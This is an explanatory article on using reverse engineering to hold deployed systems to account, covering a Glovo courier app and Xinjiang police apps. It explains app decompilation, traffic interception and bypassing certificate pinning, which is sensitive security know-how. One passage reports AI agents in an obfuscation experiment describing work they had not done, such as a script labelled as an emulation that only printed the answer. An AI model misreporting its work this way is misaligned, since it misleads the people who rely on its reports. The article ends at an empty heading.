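# Reverse engineering as a tool for external accountability of deployed AI systems

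## What outsiders can inspect in a deployed AI system

Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by examining it without its design documents. Security analysts use it to study malicious software, and cheaters use it on games. Journalists, trade unions and academic researchers have adopted the same methods to learn how software affects the people it ranks, scores or monitors when the company or agency in charge will not disclose this.

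External accountability means that people outside an organisation establish what its system does, using evidence the organisation did not select for them, and can then press it to answer for the system's effects. An audit does not meet this definition if the developer hires the auditor and supplies the documents, however harsh the findings.

In journalism, the idea of using reverse engineering for accountability goes back to *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (Diakopoulos, 2013), a report for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Diakopoulos doubted that the public could rely on disclosure, because companies guard their trade secrets and reputations and fear that people will game a ranking once they know its rules. American freedom-of-information law also lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets in software they buy. Reverse engineering was the more adversarial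 route, and Diakopoulos wanted reporters to combine it with interviews and documents, because a system's behaviour seldom reveals why its designers built it that way.

### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical delivery company's app scores every courier and offers the better-paid orders to those with the highest scores. In *Mobile reverse engineering to empower the gig economy workers and labor unions*, Agosti and Priori describe five years of work on similar real apps, including Glovo's, for workers who find that "an app is their boss".

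The client is the part of the system on the courier's phone. It consists of code that displays orders and reads the phone's sensors, along with files such as settings and images. Sometimes the files include an on-device model, a trained model that runs on the phone. Anyone with a phone can get a copy of the client and open it. The client exchanges messages with the company's computers over an encrypted link. An outsider can record this traffic at the phone's end and, with more effort, read it.

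The server side, beyond the link, includes the programs that match orders to couriers, the records of past deliveries and the scoring model. *A non-technical researcher’s guide to studying mobile tracking and materialising data flows* (Langton and Ng, 2026) points out that server code is out of reach from the user's side. Outsiders can still query the scoring model by behaving like a courier and noting how the score changes. They cannot query other parts of the server side even in this way. For example, a file of customer complaints may feed into the score without sending anything to a courier's phone.

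People also decide how to act on the output. A dispatcher may follow the score or overrule it, and a manager may close the accounts of couriers who fall below some threshold. Outsiders can't see these decisions by analyzing the software, but they can sometimes learn about them through interviews, internal documents and legal demands.

### Taking the client apart

An Android app comes as a single file, the APK (Android package). An investigator can download it from a site such as APKMirror, which collects the packages of popular free apps, or copy it from a phone that already has the app. Older versions are also worth collecting, because comparing them shows when a permission or a piece of tracking code first appeared. Langton and Ng explain that opening iPhone packages takes more aggressive methods and still does not yield readable source code, so most tools and published findings concern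 Android. A finding about the Android version of a service may not hold for the iPhone version.

Static analysis means reading a program's code and files without running it. Before release, the developer's tools turn readable source code into a machine-readable form. Decompiling reverses this and produces a readable approximation of the source. Investigators decompiled a police app from Xinjiang. In the delivery app, they might find the addresses of the company's servers, the names of the data fields the app sends, and the rule for when it reads the courier's location. The app's package also contains a manifest, which lists the permissions the app can request, such as access to contacts or photos.

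Exodus Privacy, a free web service, automates some of this work by comparing an app's code with a database of text strings from known trackers, which are third-party code that collects data about users. Langton and Ng cite a comparison in which different tools found the same permissions in an app but differed considerably on its trackers because they relied on different databases.

Developers can obfuscate their code to make it harder to read when decompiled. The mildest kind of obfuscation only changes names. Renaming a block of code from CreditCardProcessor to "a", for example, removes a clue to what it does. Stronger kinds keep the text inside the app encrypted until it is used, or encrypt the main program and add a small loader that decrypts it when the app starts.

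Strong protection is uncommon among Android apps overall. Quarkslab's *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild* describes a survey of about 2.45 million apps for traces of 28 protection products. About 4 per cent of the apps matched, and most of those had little beyond renaming, which Google's standard build tools apply anyway. The proportion was higher among games and finance apps, and far higher in Chinese app stores. On Huawei's, 43 per cent of apps used a packer, which encrypts an app's code. The survey could detect only products that had a signature, so the true figures are probably higher. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (2025), which covers more than half a million apps, found that obfuscation increased by nearly 13 per cent overall between 2016 and 2023.

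These protections don't stop an analyst who has the whole program, controls the phone and can take as long as necessary. Their designers mostly accept this and aim to delay the analysis.

Language models have made reverse engineering faster, at least for beginners. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts as they reverse engineered two programs. With a language model's help, novices understood the code about twice as fast, while experts gained very little. That helps a newsroom or union with no specialist on staff, but the results need checking. In *Defeating AI-assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* (August 2026), Quarkslab, which sells software protection, set AI agents to recover hidden text from obfuscated programs. The agents often succeeded by running fragments of the code and reading off the result, without undoing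 the obfuscation. Some of their reports described work they had not done. One agent delivered a script labelled in its header as an emulation of the program, but the script only printed the answer. An investigator should reproduce an AI agent's finding about an app before publishing it.

### Running the app and reading its traffic

Static analysis lists what the app could do, but the investigator has to run the app under observation to see what it does. This is called dynamic analysis. Investigators usually set aside a separate phone and invent a user for it. They may also "root" the phone, taking over administrator rights that manufacturers normally withhold, so that they can alter the system and its apps.

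Traffic analysis examines the data a phone exchanges over the network. Even if the encryption is intact, a recording shows which computers the phone contacts, when, and how much data it sends. That is often enough to identify a third party that the privacy policy leaves out. To read the contents, an investigator has to make the phone trust a certificate that the investigator controls.

Before an app sends confidential data, it checks that the server belongs to the right organisation. The server proves this with a certificate, a digital document signed by a certificate authority, and every phone has a list of trusted authorities. To read the app's messages, an investigator adds their own authority to the list and routes the phone's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes messages between the phone and the server. *About Certificates*, a manual page for the free proxy program mitmproxy,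 describes how the proxy pauses the app's connection, contacts the real server and copies the identifying details from its certificate. The proxy then generates a forged certificate with the same details, signed by the investigator's authority. If the app accepts the forgery, the proxy can decrypt each message, save a readable copy, encrypt the message again and send it on.

Apps on current Android phones usually reject the forged certificate an investigator uses to intercept their encrypted traffic. *Changes to Trusted Certificate Authorities in Android Nougat* (Brubaker, 2016) announced that apps built for Nougat or later would by default ignore any certificate authority the user had added. An investigator with a rooted phone can get round this by adding their authority to the system's preinstalled ones. Certificate pinning is a stricter defence. The developer puts hashes (short computed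 fingerprints) of particular public keys into the app, which then rejects any connection whose certificates contain none of those keys (Android Developers, *Network security configuration*). The forged certificate fails this test whatever authorities the phone trusts, so the investigator has to modify the app to remove the check. Free tools do this automatically. The recorded traffic then comes from an altered copy of the app, so a careful investigator documents exactly what they changed.

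Another way around pinning is to read the data before the app encrypts it. Frida, a free toolkit, can attach to a running program and log each call to a chosen function (a block of code that other parts of the program can run), along with its inputs and result. The demonstration on its website intercepts calls to the function that sends data into the encrypted connection and prints each request before it is encrypted. In the delivery app, the same method would show which piece of code requested the courier's location and when, which is hard to tell from traffic alone.

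Some developers build in checks for Frida, rooting or a simulated phone. An app that detects any of these may refuse to run or, according to Quarkslab, return false results to mislead the analyst. False results are worse for an investigator because nothing visibly fails. *SoK* (2025), a study of self-protection in mobile apps, found at least some protection in almost every app. But 24.1 per cent of the Android apps and 73.6 per cent of the iPhone apps had fewer than half of the recommended measures, and many common measures were easy to bypass one at a time.

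### Black-box and white-box access

White-box access to a model means being able to inspect its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal computation. Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to the model and see its outputs.

Access to an app is separate from access to the model it uses. Someone who decompiles a delivery app can inspect the whole client, including how it packages a courier's location and displays the courier's score. The scoring model runs on the company's computers and remains a black box to them. Outsiders may be able to get the weights only if the developer ships the model inside the app.

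A black box still has "two little openings", as Diakopoulos put it, the input and the output. What an investigator can learn depends on how much of the input they can control and how much of the output they can see. For a story on search engines, Diakopoulos fed 110 sex-related words to the autocomplete functions of Google and Bing and recorded which ones produced no suggestions. He chose every input and saw every output. Inputs were harder to produce for the Wall Street Journal's 2013 study of online prices, because its reporters had to simulate shoppers in different places and with different browsing histories. At the retailer Staples, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90 per cent of the pricing pattern. Retailers also run their own experiments on visitors, which look like noise to an investigator.

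New York City's teacher ratings were even harder to inspect because only the output was available. Media organisations obtained the scores through a records request but could not see the data behind them. Scores for the same teacher in different classes correlated at only 24 per cent. This is strong evidence that the ratings were unreliable, but it does not show what went wrong inside the model.

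The courier score falls between these cases. An investigator with a courier account can decline orders and see whether the score drops, but the score may also depend on customers' ratings and other couriers' behaviour, which the investigator doesn't control.

### From code to a person

Suppose that an analyst decompiles the delivery app and finds a routine that records a courier's location after the shift has ended. A headline saying that the company punishes couriers for where they go in their free time would need six separate claims to be true:

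1. **The code is present.** The decompiled package contains the routine.
2. **It can be reached.** Something in the app can call the routine. Leftovers from an abandoned feature may have no such connection, and a feature flag, a switch that the company often sets from its server, may keep the routine off.
3. **It runs for ordinary users.** The routine operates on a normal courier's phone, and not only on a test phone where the analyst has forced it to start.
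4. **Data leaves the device.** The off-shift location appears in the traffic to the company.
5. **The server uses the data.** The location changes the score, and does not merely sit in a log.
6. **A person is affected.** Some courier lost orders, pay or an account as a result.

Static analysis can establish that tracking code is present in an app and often that the app can reach it, but little more. Langton and Ng warn that it produces false positives, since an app may never execute the tracking code it contains. A claim that the code runs therefore needs separate evidence.

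Running an app once is not enough to show what happens to ordinary users. Langton and Ng note that a clean research phone with an invented user may give different results from a personal phone with years of tracking behind it. Diakopoulos describes a related problem in an investigation by Michael Keller, then at The Daily Beast. Keller wanted to know which sensitive words the iPhone's spelling correction left alone, and began by querying the phone's software interface directly. But when a person typed the words, the iPhone corrected some that the interface had not, so Keller had to start again with simulated iPhones and a script that typed like a human.

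Intercepted traffic can prove that a courier's phone sent out its location, but outsiders mostly have to infer what the company does with that data on its servers. In 2012, ProPublica collected thousands of fundraising emails from the Obama campaign, surveyed the recipients, and reported in one instance that the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election, its reporters learned that the campaign had used donation history, which correlated with age. Researchers studying couriers could make the same mistake if the couriers who roam furthest after work also decline the most orders.

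An AI system's effect on a person usually leaves the least trace in the software. If a dispatcher routinely ignores a courier's score, a low score may not harm the courier. To show that it did, an investigator needs pay records, the message that closed an account, or someone from the company who will talk.

Failing to find the routine in the app would not clear the company either. Its servers already hold the time and place of every delivery, and the company could compute a harmful score from that data without any code in the app.

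## Decompiled code from police and border apps

Police and other officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, use an app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), one of the region's main surveillance systems. The platform gathers data about residents and flags people to officials as possible threats. The authorities have sent some of those people to "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) studies the app mainly through its decompiled code. The investigators had no cooperation from the police or the contractor and never connected to the platform, so the study is a good test of how much outsiders can learn from an app alone.

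Human Rights Watch had first reported on the platform in February 2018, using government procurement notices. The notices listed data sources, such as cameras and checkpoints, but not the behaviour that would get a person flagged. Much of that information turned out to be in the app's menus and forms.

### How investigators opened the IJOP app

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and did not name its source. The copy was version 2.1.2.7762, published on 20 November 2017, so the findings describe only that build, and the police may have changed the system many times since.

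The IJOP app came from an unnamed source and could have been a fake, so Human Rights Watch showed screenshots to someone familiar with the app, who recognised it. A stronger check used the app's signature. Android developers sign each app with a private key, and the package carries a matching certificate. The IJOP app's certificate matched the one on another app, which Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company had officially released. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor whose subsidiary supplied the platform, wholly owned Hebei Far East at the time. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of both companies in February 2019 and had received no answer when it published.

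Human Rights Watch began reverse engineering the app on its own, then hired Cure53, a Berlin security company. The Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances, paid for the review. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) covers ten days of work in late November 2018, excluding preparation and writing. The team avoided anything that might alert the people running the app or its servers. Human Rights Watch did not connect to the servers either, and had no username or password.

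Without a login, Cure53 could not see everything the app displays, because the app fills many of its screens with data from the server. Each screen in an Android app is a component called an activity, and an app can block other programs from opening its activities. Cure53 altered the package to lift this restriction, then opened the screens one by one with commands from a computer. Some appeared as complete forms, but others were blank or crashed the app because nobody was logged in, and the team could study those only by reading the code. Cure53 also made a copy with English labels and wrote instructions for it, so that Human Rights Watch's researchers could explore the app without programming skills.

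### From a database column to a claim

One decompiled file contains the command that creates a table called PERSON_INFO on the officer's phone. The table has columns named HEIGHT, BLOOD, POLITICAL_STATUS, RELIGIOUS_ATMOSPHERE and ASYLUM_EDUCATE_REASON, the last of which Cure53 took to concern re-education. The existence of these columns doesn't show who fills them in, or whether anyone does.

Cure53 found further evidence about BLOOD by opening the app's data-collection screen, which has an input field for blood type and another for political views. Human Rights Watch reports that officers submit this form to the central system. It also reports that the authorities were collecting blood types, along with DNA samples and iris scans, from all residents aged 12 to 65, which is consistent with the app having a blood-type field. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the app directs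 officers to record people's blood types. They do not show how many blood types the platform holds, and neither team saw a completed form reach it.

Cure53 found no screen that used the RELIGIOUS_ATMOSPHERE column or the one on re-education, and guessed that headquarters sent the data to the phones. So a single line of code supports a strong claim about blood type but only a weak one about religious atmosphere. Cure53 obscured this difference in its conclusions by listing the recording of religious atmosphere among the main points. The claim about religious atmosphere may still be right, since Human Rights Watch interpreted the code of a second collection page, which it couldn't display, as collecting a person's religious status.

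An app's code can also reveal data that its screens don't show. One form deals with "overdue" people, who have stayed abroad longer than the authorities accept. Cure53 searched the code behind it for every instruction that adds a value to the outgoing message. These values included the phone's latitude and longitude and the officer's identity, which are not on the form and so would not appear in screenshots of it.

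### What officers had to record

Menus are useful evidence because the developer has to write out every option. One menu in the IJOP app lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who went on the hajj without state permission, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", people who gave up their smartphones and people who seldom use their front door. Human Rights Watch, which published the full list, noted that most of the behaviour has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion and took this as a sign that the platform watches everyone in the region.

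Another screen alerts the officer to unusual electricity use, giving the dates and a meter reading. The officer investigates, picks a reason from a menu, and records whether the police should investigate further. The menu includes new household appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and no explanation. An outsider can infer from this screen that the platform receives electricity data from somewhere and that the server applies some rule to identify unusual use, though the investigators did not find that rule in the app. Cure53 suggested that the police might defend the feature as a way to find indoor cannabis farms or cryptocurrency mining. That defence is less convincing given an article, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which researchers affiliated with CETC and the Xinjiang police discuss predicting people's "socio-political threat level" from their electricity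 use.

Officers also use a form in the app to record whether a person uses any of 51 network tools, and under what account name. The list includes WhatsApp, Skype, Telegram and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people in China use to get round internet censorship. Human Rights Watch wrote that the app labels all 51 as suspicious. In the code that Cure53 printed, the list is called "network_tool", and Cure53 thought it might help build a general picture of what software a person knows. It is reasonable to infer that the tools are treated as suspicious, because officers use the list when they investigate people the system has flagged, and a separate menu for phone checks counts VPNs as suspicious content. But as Cure53 acknowledged, the code does not show what happens to the report after the officer sends it.

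The most serious instructions concern "matched" people, whom the system identifies at checkpoints by their ID cards, phones or faces. The code has three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. Human Rights Watch asked Cure53 who chose the response. Cure53 found signs that headquarters did, and that officers might be able to change it.

Cure53's answer includes a routine that checks whether the officer has confirmed an arrest. If the form's arrest section is visible and its box is not ticked, the routine returns a message telling the officer to report that the arrest has been made. In another of the app's forms, the upload starts only if the equivalent check returns no message. An officer with an arrest order on the screen therefore probably could not submit the first form without confirming the arrest, though Cure53 never saw the form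 in use.

The app contains little sign of advanced AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. The organization could not tell how much the central system used more complex analysis, and called it "largely a black box". One menu also suggests a gap in the system's data. Officers can report that someone has gone "off-grid" because the person has left Xinjiang. The platform would presumably already have that information if it were connected to police systems elsewhere in China.

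### Cure53's grades of certainty

Cure53 gave each of its 24 findings one of four grades.

| Grade | Meaning | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven | The code and the screen clearly indicate a human rights violation | 3 | Form field for blood type |
| Evident | The code strongly suggests a violation | 1 | List of network tools |
| Assumed | There are signs of a violation, but the wider context is unknown | 15 | Column for religious atmosphere |
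| Unclear | Cure53 could not confirm the suspicion | 5 | Code for looking up books |

These counts come from the headings of the individual findings. Cure53 refers to four proven violations in its introduction, which matches the headings only if the Evident finding counts as proven. Either way, at least 20 of the 24 findings needed more evidence.

The grades also combine two judgements, whether a feature exists and whether it violates human rights. Cure53 used the European Convention on Human Rights as its baseline, although China is not a party to it, and said it was not making a final legal judgement. One of the three Proven findings is that officers can report tools and materials for making explosives. The feature certainly exists, but police in many countries would record the same thing. The grades are more useful as a guide to how sure Cure53 was about the software than as a judgement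 on human rights violations.

Many of the less certain findings depend on what the developers meant by a name. Human Rights Watch suspected that a screen called ToolsListActivity was for tracking people who owned sharpening tools, but Cure53 opened the related form and found that it recorded software. Cure53 made a similar mistake when it reported that the app tracked car radios, apparently because the code for some vehicle checks was in a folder called "radio_car". Human Rights Watch had noticed that "radio" sometimes stood for a Chinese term meaning "picked" or "matched". Its published study describes the same fields (the driver's phone number, contraband, the need for a second check) as part of a form for "matched" vehicles, not car radios.

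Human Rights Watch also found a class, or unit of code, called SearchBookContents, which refers to ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The class probably had nothing to do with policing. It was in a package for reading bank cards and mentions ZXing, an open-source barcode scanner, and Cure53 could not find anything in the app that used it. Dead code like this is common because developers often import a ready-made component for one feature and get the rest of it as well. Human Rights Watch had wondered whether officers scanned books to check them against a list of banned titles, which was plausible in Xinjiang, but it left the idea out of its study.

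### Connecting the app to people

The code describes only invented people. A sample alert concerns a "suspicious person" called Zhang San, the Chinese equivalent of John Doe, who shows strong religious feeling. The sample indicates what the developers expected an alert to look like, but it does not record a real alert.

Human Rights Watch used interviews from an earlier investigation to connect the app with real people. A woman it calls Inzhu said that officials found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them it came installed on new phones in the country where he lived, and they asked for a receipt. She sent one, and soon afterwards the authorities took him to a camp. A man it calls Ehmet said that after his release from a camp in 2017, his ID card set off a sound at checkpoints whenever he tried to leave his home region.

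These accounts closely match the app's menus and alerts. Human Rights Watch recorded them in 2018, before it published anything about the code, so the interviewees are unlikely to have shaped their stories to fit it. But the accounts don't show that the platform caused either decision. An officer could have acted independently or used a list from another system. Leaked police records about who was flagged and detained are better evidence of the platform's role.

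### The Face++ correction

Human Rights Watch had to withdraw one of its claims. In the first edition, published on 2 May 2019, it stated that the app used Face++, a face recognition product of the Chinese company Megvii, to compare people's faces with their ID photos. A footnote added that companies must buy a licence to use Face++ in an app, which implied that Megvii had sold one. The recommendations to companies operating in Xinjiang also named Face++.

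The day before publication, Megvii had told Human Rights Watch that it had no relationship with the platform. On 27 May the company added that, according to its access logs, nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code, which was part of the log-in function, was inoperable. It published a correction and removed the company's name from its recommendations. Dai reported the reversal in the South China Morning Post (*AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*). In the corrected study, Human Rights Watch still says that the app has a function for matching faces to ID photos, but no longer attributes it to Megvii.

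The app did contain Face++ code, but Human Rights Watch wrongly inferred that the app used it and, from that, that the two companies did business. It also confused a face-matching function with the Face++ code in the log-in, which was in a different part of the app. The team had no account, so it could not log in and watch which code ran, which made its mistakes hard to notice. None of Cure53's 24 findings dealt with Face++, so the claim had no grade that could have warned readers. Investigators risk making the same mistake with any dormant feature, such as the face recognition code found in Meta's app.

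The correction depended partly on Megvii, the company under suspicion. Human Rights Watch could confirm that the code did not work, but only Megvii had the logs showing whether anyone had used the account.

### BXAQ, JingWang and the lists of hashes

In July 2019 the technology news site Motherboard, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *The New York Times* and two other news organisations reported that Chinese guards at a crossing from Kyrgyzstan into Xinjiang were taking travellers' phones and installing an Android app called BXAQ or Fengcai. One traveller gave reporters a copy. A *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reporter then crossed the border and got the same app. This was much better evidence than Human Rights Watch had for the IJOP app, because it established that the copy was genuine and that officials were using it on ordinary travellers.

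Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "BXAQ" 03.2019* (2019) describes another ten-day review, with two findings rated Proven, two Assumed and one Unclear. BXAQ requires no login, so the analysts could run it and examine its output. The app gathered contacts, calendar entries, call records, text messages and a list of installed apps into a single file, which it sent without encryption or a password to an address that exists only on a local network. When a guard uninstalled the app, it also deleted the phone's Wi-Fi connection. Cure53 inferred that guards connect the phone to a police hotspot, scan it, upload the file and remove the app. Only a small encrypted file with the time of the scan stays on the phone.

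BXAQ also searches the phone's storage for particular files, which it identifies by their MD5 hashes, or 32-character fingerprints. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even one byte of a file changes its hash completely. The app computes the hash of every file in the phone's external storage and compares it with a built-in list. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Code in Chinese surveillance app analysed* (2019) reports that the list has 73,315 entries. Thorsten Holz and Moritz Contag, who did the analysis, had to work from machine code to understand the helper program that does the scanning.

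An investigator can identify a file on the list only by hashing a copy they already have and finding a match, because a hash can't be turned back into the file it came from. To do this for thousands of entries, the team needed a huge collection of files. VirusTotal, a service where people upload files to check them for viruses, has one that can be searched by hash. Motherboard reports that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found entries from the list in VirusTotal, and that the Bochum researchers then downloaded some of the files. BXAQ's list also gives each file's size, which provided a second check on a match.

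In this way the researchers identified about 1,300 files. Using other sources, they and the reporters reconstructed more than 2,000, or roughly 3 per cent of the list. Some were clearly extremist, such as the Islamic State magazine *Rumiyah*. Others were parts of the Quran, documents about the Dalai Lama, a book on Syria by the terrorism scholar Charles Lister, and a song by the Japanese metal band Unholy Grave, which has recorded a track called "Taiwan: Another China".

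An accidental match of both hash and size is so unlikely that each identification can be treated as certain, so the reporters had solid grounds to write that guards were searching for harmless material. But the identified files can't show how much of the list is harmless, because they aren't a random sample. Somebody had uploaded them to VirusTotal or left them elsewhere online. The other 97 per cent may include private recordings that never circulated publicly and many near-copies of the known files, since saving a video in a different format changes its hash.

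What happens after a match is also uncertain. Cure53 could not trigger a "hit" because it had only the hashes and none of the listed files to put on a test phone. It graded its account of the file search as Assumed.

JingWang, an older app, was meant for residents. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App* reports that the authorities began requiring people in Xinjiang to install it in 2017 and that police enforced this with spot checks on the street. Decompiled code published by the Open Technology Fund shows that JingWang looks for 19 types of file, mostly audio, video and images, and records each file's name, location, size and MD5 hash. It sends the results to a server without encryption.

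Cure53 compared the two apps and found that JingWang has an official-looking icon and seems designed to stay on the phone, whereas BXAQ has Android's default icon and disappears after the scan. BXAQ also requests more permissions, and Cure53 judged it more intrusive. Motherboard reported that the apps' lists of forbidden files only partly overlap. According to a memo that the Open Technology Fund gave Cure53, both apps were on the same server as the IJOP app, which suggests a common distributor.

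Apps like BXAQ and JingWang are easier for outsiders to obtain than the IJOP app, because the authorities put them on the phones of the people they are watching, any of whom can pass on a copy. Motherboard posted BXAQ online, where other analysts could check the findings without trusting the newsrooms or a fund financed by the US government. Several antivirus companies then began to flag it as malware. Neither the Chinese authorities nor the app's developer responded to Motherboard's questions.

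### The cost of decompiling, and what AI changes

Cure53 spent ten days on the IJOP app, a small part of the total work. Human Rights Watch says its reverse engineering ran from January 2018 to February 2019, and it thanks an outside security expert, Greg Walton, who "volunteered countless hours". The study also needed a grant, people who could read Chinese, and a researcher who already knew how policing in Xinjiang worked. Analysing BXAQ took five news organisations and several technical teams.

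The IJOP app's developers had left descriptive names such as OverduePersonAddFeedActivity in place, so turning the app back into readable code probably took less effort than finding out what the names meant and how the screens were connected. Human Rights Watch told Cure53 that it found the app hard to understand without knowing how the screens were related, and asked for a workflow diagram. Cure53 provided a guide to tracing the connections by hand.

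Language models can now do much of this tracing and translation. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, mainly novices benefited. If that holds for something as large as a police app, organisations like Human Rights Watch could do more of the work before hiring a specialist.

Using a model to read the code faster would not necessarily have prevented the errors in these cases. A model could misread "radio_car" as Cure53 did, and it could describe the Face++ code accurately without identifying that it didn't work. An investigator who uses a model to find a suspicious feature should still locate the code, check that other code calls it, and open the relevant screen where possible. Viewing the parts of the IJOP app that stayed blank would have required an officer's login.

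## Intercepted traffic from courier apps and AI assistants

The investigators who studied Glovo's courier app used a login that a courier lent them. Glovo is a Spanish delivery company, and its Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, signed up more than 120,000 couriers between 2016 and 2023. Agosti and Priori ran the app and monitored it, first in a group called Tracking Exposed and later as Reversing.Works. Italy's data protection authority then inspected Foodinho's systems, so many of the investigators' claims can be compared with what was on the company's servers.

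### A borrowed account

Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* reports that some Glovo couriers in Turin lost access to their accounts in 2019 after taking part in a strike. The fund later gave the investigators a grant of €44,500. *Reverse engineering per le masse* (Priori, 2024) describes one courier whose account disappeared the day after a strike. Glovo attributed the disappearance to an unspecified technical error on its servers. The courier's lawyer used European data protection law to request the data behind the dismissal, and the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration details.

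Agosti and Priori could not record traffic from a banned account or recreate the same conditions with a volunteer's account. They gave up on finding out why the courier had lost the job and looked instead at what data the app collected and who received it.

Priori installed the app on a clean Android system running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and controlled it remotely. The volunteer's valid account let the app log in and run as it would for any courier. Priori then left the app running untouched for 48 hours. The app's manifest listed permission to read the location in the background.

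The team used Wireshark, a free program that copies network traffic without interfering with it, to log every connection the app made, and the proxy program mitmproxy to decrypt the app's messages. A Frida script logged the time of each request the app made to Android for the phone's latitude or longitude.

The log for 28 July 2021 shows that Glovo's app read the phone's location in Bologna at 1.58 in the morning. It doesn't show whether the app sent the location anywhere, or which part of the app requested it. Like most apps, Glovo's contained software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that runs inside the app.

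One decrypted message carried the phone's latitude, longitude and altitude to Braze, a company that sends notifications and marketing messages for apps. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, the investigators found that Braze and another company, mParticle, received couriers' contact details and location when the test user was not working a shift. Glovo's privacy policy mentioned neither company.

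The team nearly missed mParticle, which collects data on how people use an app and passes it to other services. When Priori repeated the test in September 2022, the proxy could not connect to mParticle, although the team knew that the app contained its SDK. The Wireshark log showed the app breaking off the connection as soon as the proxy presented its forged certificate, which meant that the mParticle code was using certificate pinning. Priori used Frida to disable the check, and a message appeared with the courier's coordinates and the label "Gps state changed on the device". Anyone relying on the proxy alone could have concluded that mParticle received nothing.

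These recordings are strong evidence that couriers' phones sent out location data when the couriers were off shift, and they show who received it. Priori's conclusion that the company constantly monitored its couriers goes beyond this evidence, because it depends on what the company did with the data.

### A rating of 4.5

A message sent to Glovo's own server just before midnight on 27 July 2021 contained the volunteer's name, email address and phone number. It also contained a "rating" field with the value 4.5.

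The 4.5 score didn't match the "excellence score" that Glovo's app shows couriers, or any other score the company had made public. The investigators called it a hidden rating because it was in the system but not in the app's screens or documentation. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, went further and wrote that the score was active and rated couriers' performance, and that Glovo possibly based important decisions on it. Glovo declined to comment.

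The message showed that the rating existed and that the app exchanged it with the server, but not how the company had calculated it or whether anything depended on it. A value of 4.5 looks like an average of customers' marks out of five, which probably made it tempting to infer more than the message showed.

### From the test device to the regulator

Digital Freedom Fund reports that the data protection authority rejected an informal warning the team sent in 2022 because the data were too old. Traffic evidence often has this problem. Priori notes that Glovo released a new version of the app about once a week, so a recording soon describes software that nobody uses. The team ran the test a third time in July 2023, with similar results, and sent the authority a technical report that it could check quickly. Having three sets of results also made the findings harder to dismiss as a temporary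 fault. The team's 2023 report for the European Trade Union Institute, *Exercising workers' rights in algorithmic management systems*, recommends this combination of unions, reverse engineering and data protection authorities to workers elsewhere.

By then the authority was already investigating Foodinho for another reason. On 1 October 2022 a courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later the company's system sent a message to his account saying Glovo had deactivated it for breaking the terms and conditions. The authority opened a case after reading press reports about this, and Italy's financial police inspected the company on its behalf in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023.

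*Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024), the authority's decision in the case, records that the authority received a report about the courier app on 7 July 2023. The authority added the report to the existing case, and inspectors returned to Foodinho on 26 and 27 July.

### What the inspectors confirmed

The inspectors examined the app's server side using Foodinho staff accounts. They confirmed that Braze received couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers, that mParticle received their IDs, and that Google's Firebase received their IDs and device details.

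The company itself supplied much of the evidence about location in a written reply in September 2023. While preparing it, Foodinho's technical teams found that Braze's SDK had permanent permission to collect each courier's precise position. They also found leftover code from a Google analytics product that Glovo had stopped using. This code might still have been sending couriers' IDs and the cities they worked in to Google. In *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by the European digital rights network EDRi, Reversing.Works suggests that the company had probably never analysed its own traffic until the authority asked about it.

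Foodinho said that in Italy its own tracking ran only while a courier was booked for a shift, and that the off-shift data came from the Google Maps component in the app, which collected the courier's position on its own schedule. The company received this data but said it did not use it. It added that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking. The bug could explain some of the night-time readings in the first test, but not similar results in 2022 and 2023.

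The authority concluded that the app had systematically sent couriers' positions to Google Maps and Braze outside working hours and without their knowledge. Until 22 August 2023, when Foodinho says it corrected the Braze setting, the app sent positions even when it was not active. The company argued that Braze and the others were contractors working on its behalf, so it had not improperly disclosed anything. The authority replied that companies must check what data is sent by other firms' code that they build into their apps.

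Glovo's mistake is easy to make. In July 2026 the digital rights group EFF identified several advertising SDKs that, as their makers acknowledge, collect and share users' locations by default once an app has permission to read them. A developer who overlooks the setting can share users' locations by accident. Traffic analysis will reveal the sharing, but it can't show whether the developer meant to track users.

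The investigators were right that the rating was hidden, but it turned out not to measure anyone's performance. Foodinho's representatives first told the inspectors that they did not know what it meant. They later explained that the 4.5 was left over from an old version of the app and that the server had assigned the same value to every courier since 2021. The inspectors queried the server and also got 4.5. If the company's account is correct, comparing the traffic of a few couriers would have shown the same value each time.

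However, the inspectors found a second number that had not shown up in the traffic. A table on Glovo's servers, called courier_rating, contained a value between 0 and 1 for each courier, calculated from customer feedback. Foodinho said Glovo used this value only in countries that organised shifts differently, though the system generated it for Italian couriers too. The authority ruled that the company had no reason to process either number in Italy. Foodinho removed the fixed rating in January 2024.

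It is harder to say whether any Italian courier ever lost their account because of ratings. Glovo's system offered "Bad rating" as a reason for closing or blocking an account. Foodinho said that nobody used this option in Italy, but the authority found in the company's own records that operators had disconnected couriers for bad ratings. It is unclear which rating the operators were looking at.

### What the authority added

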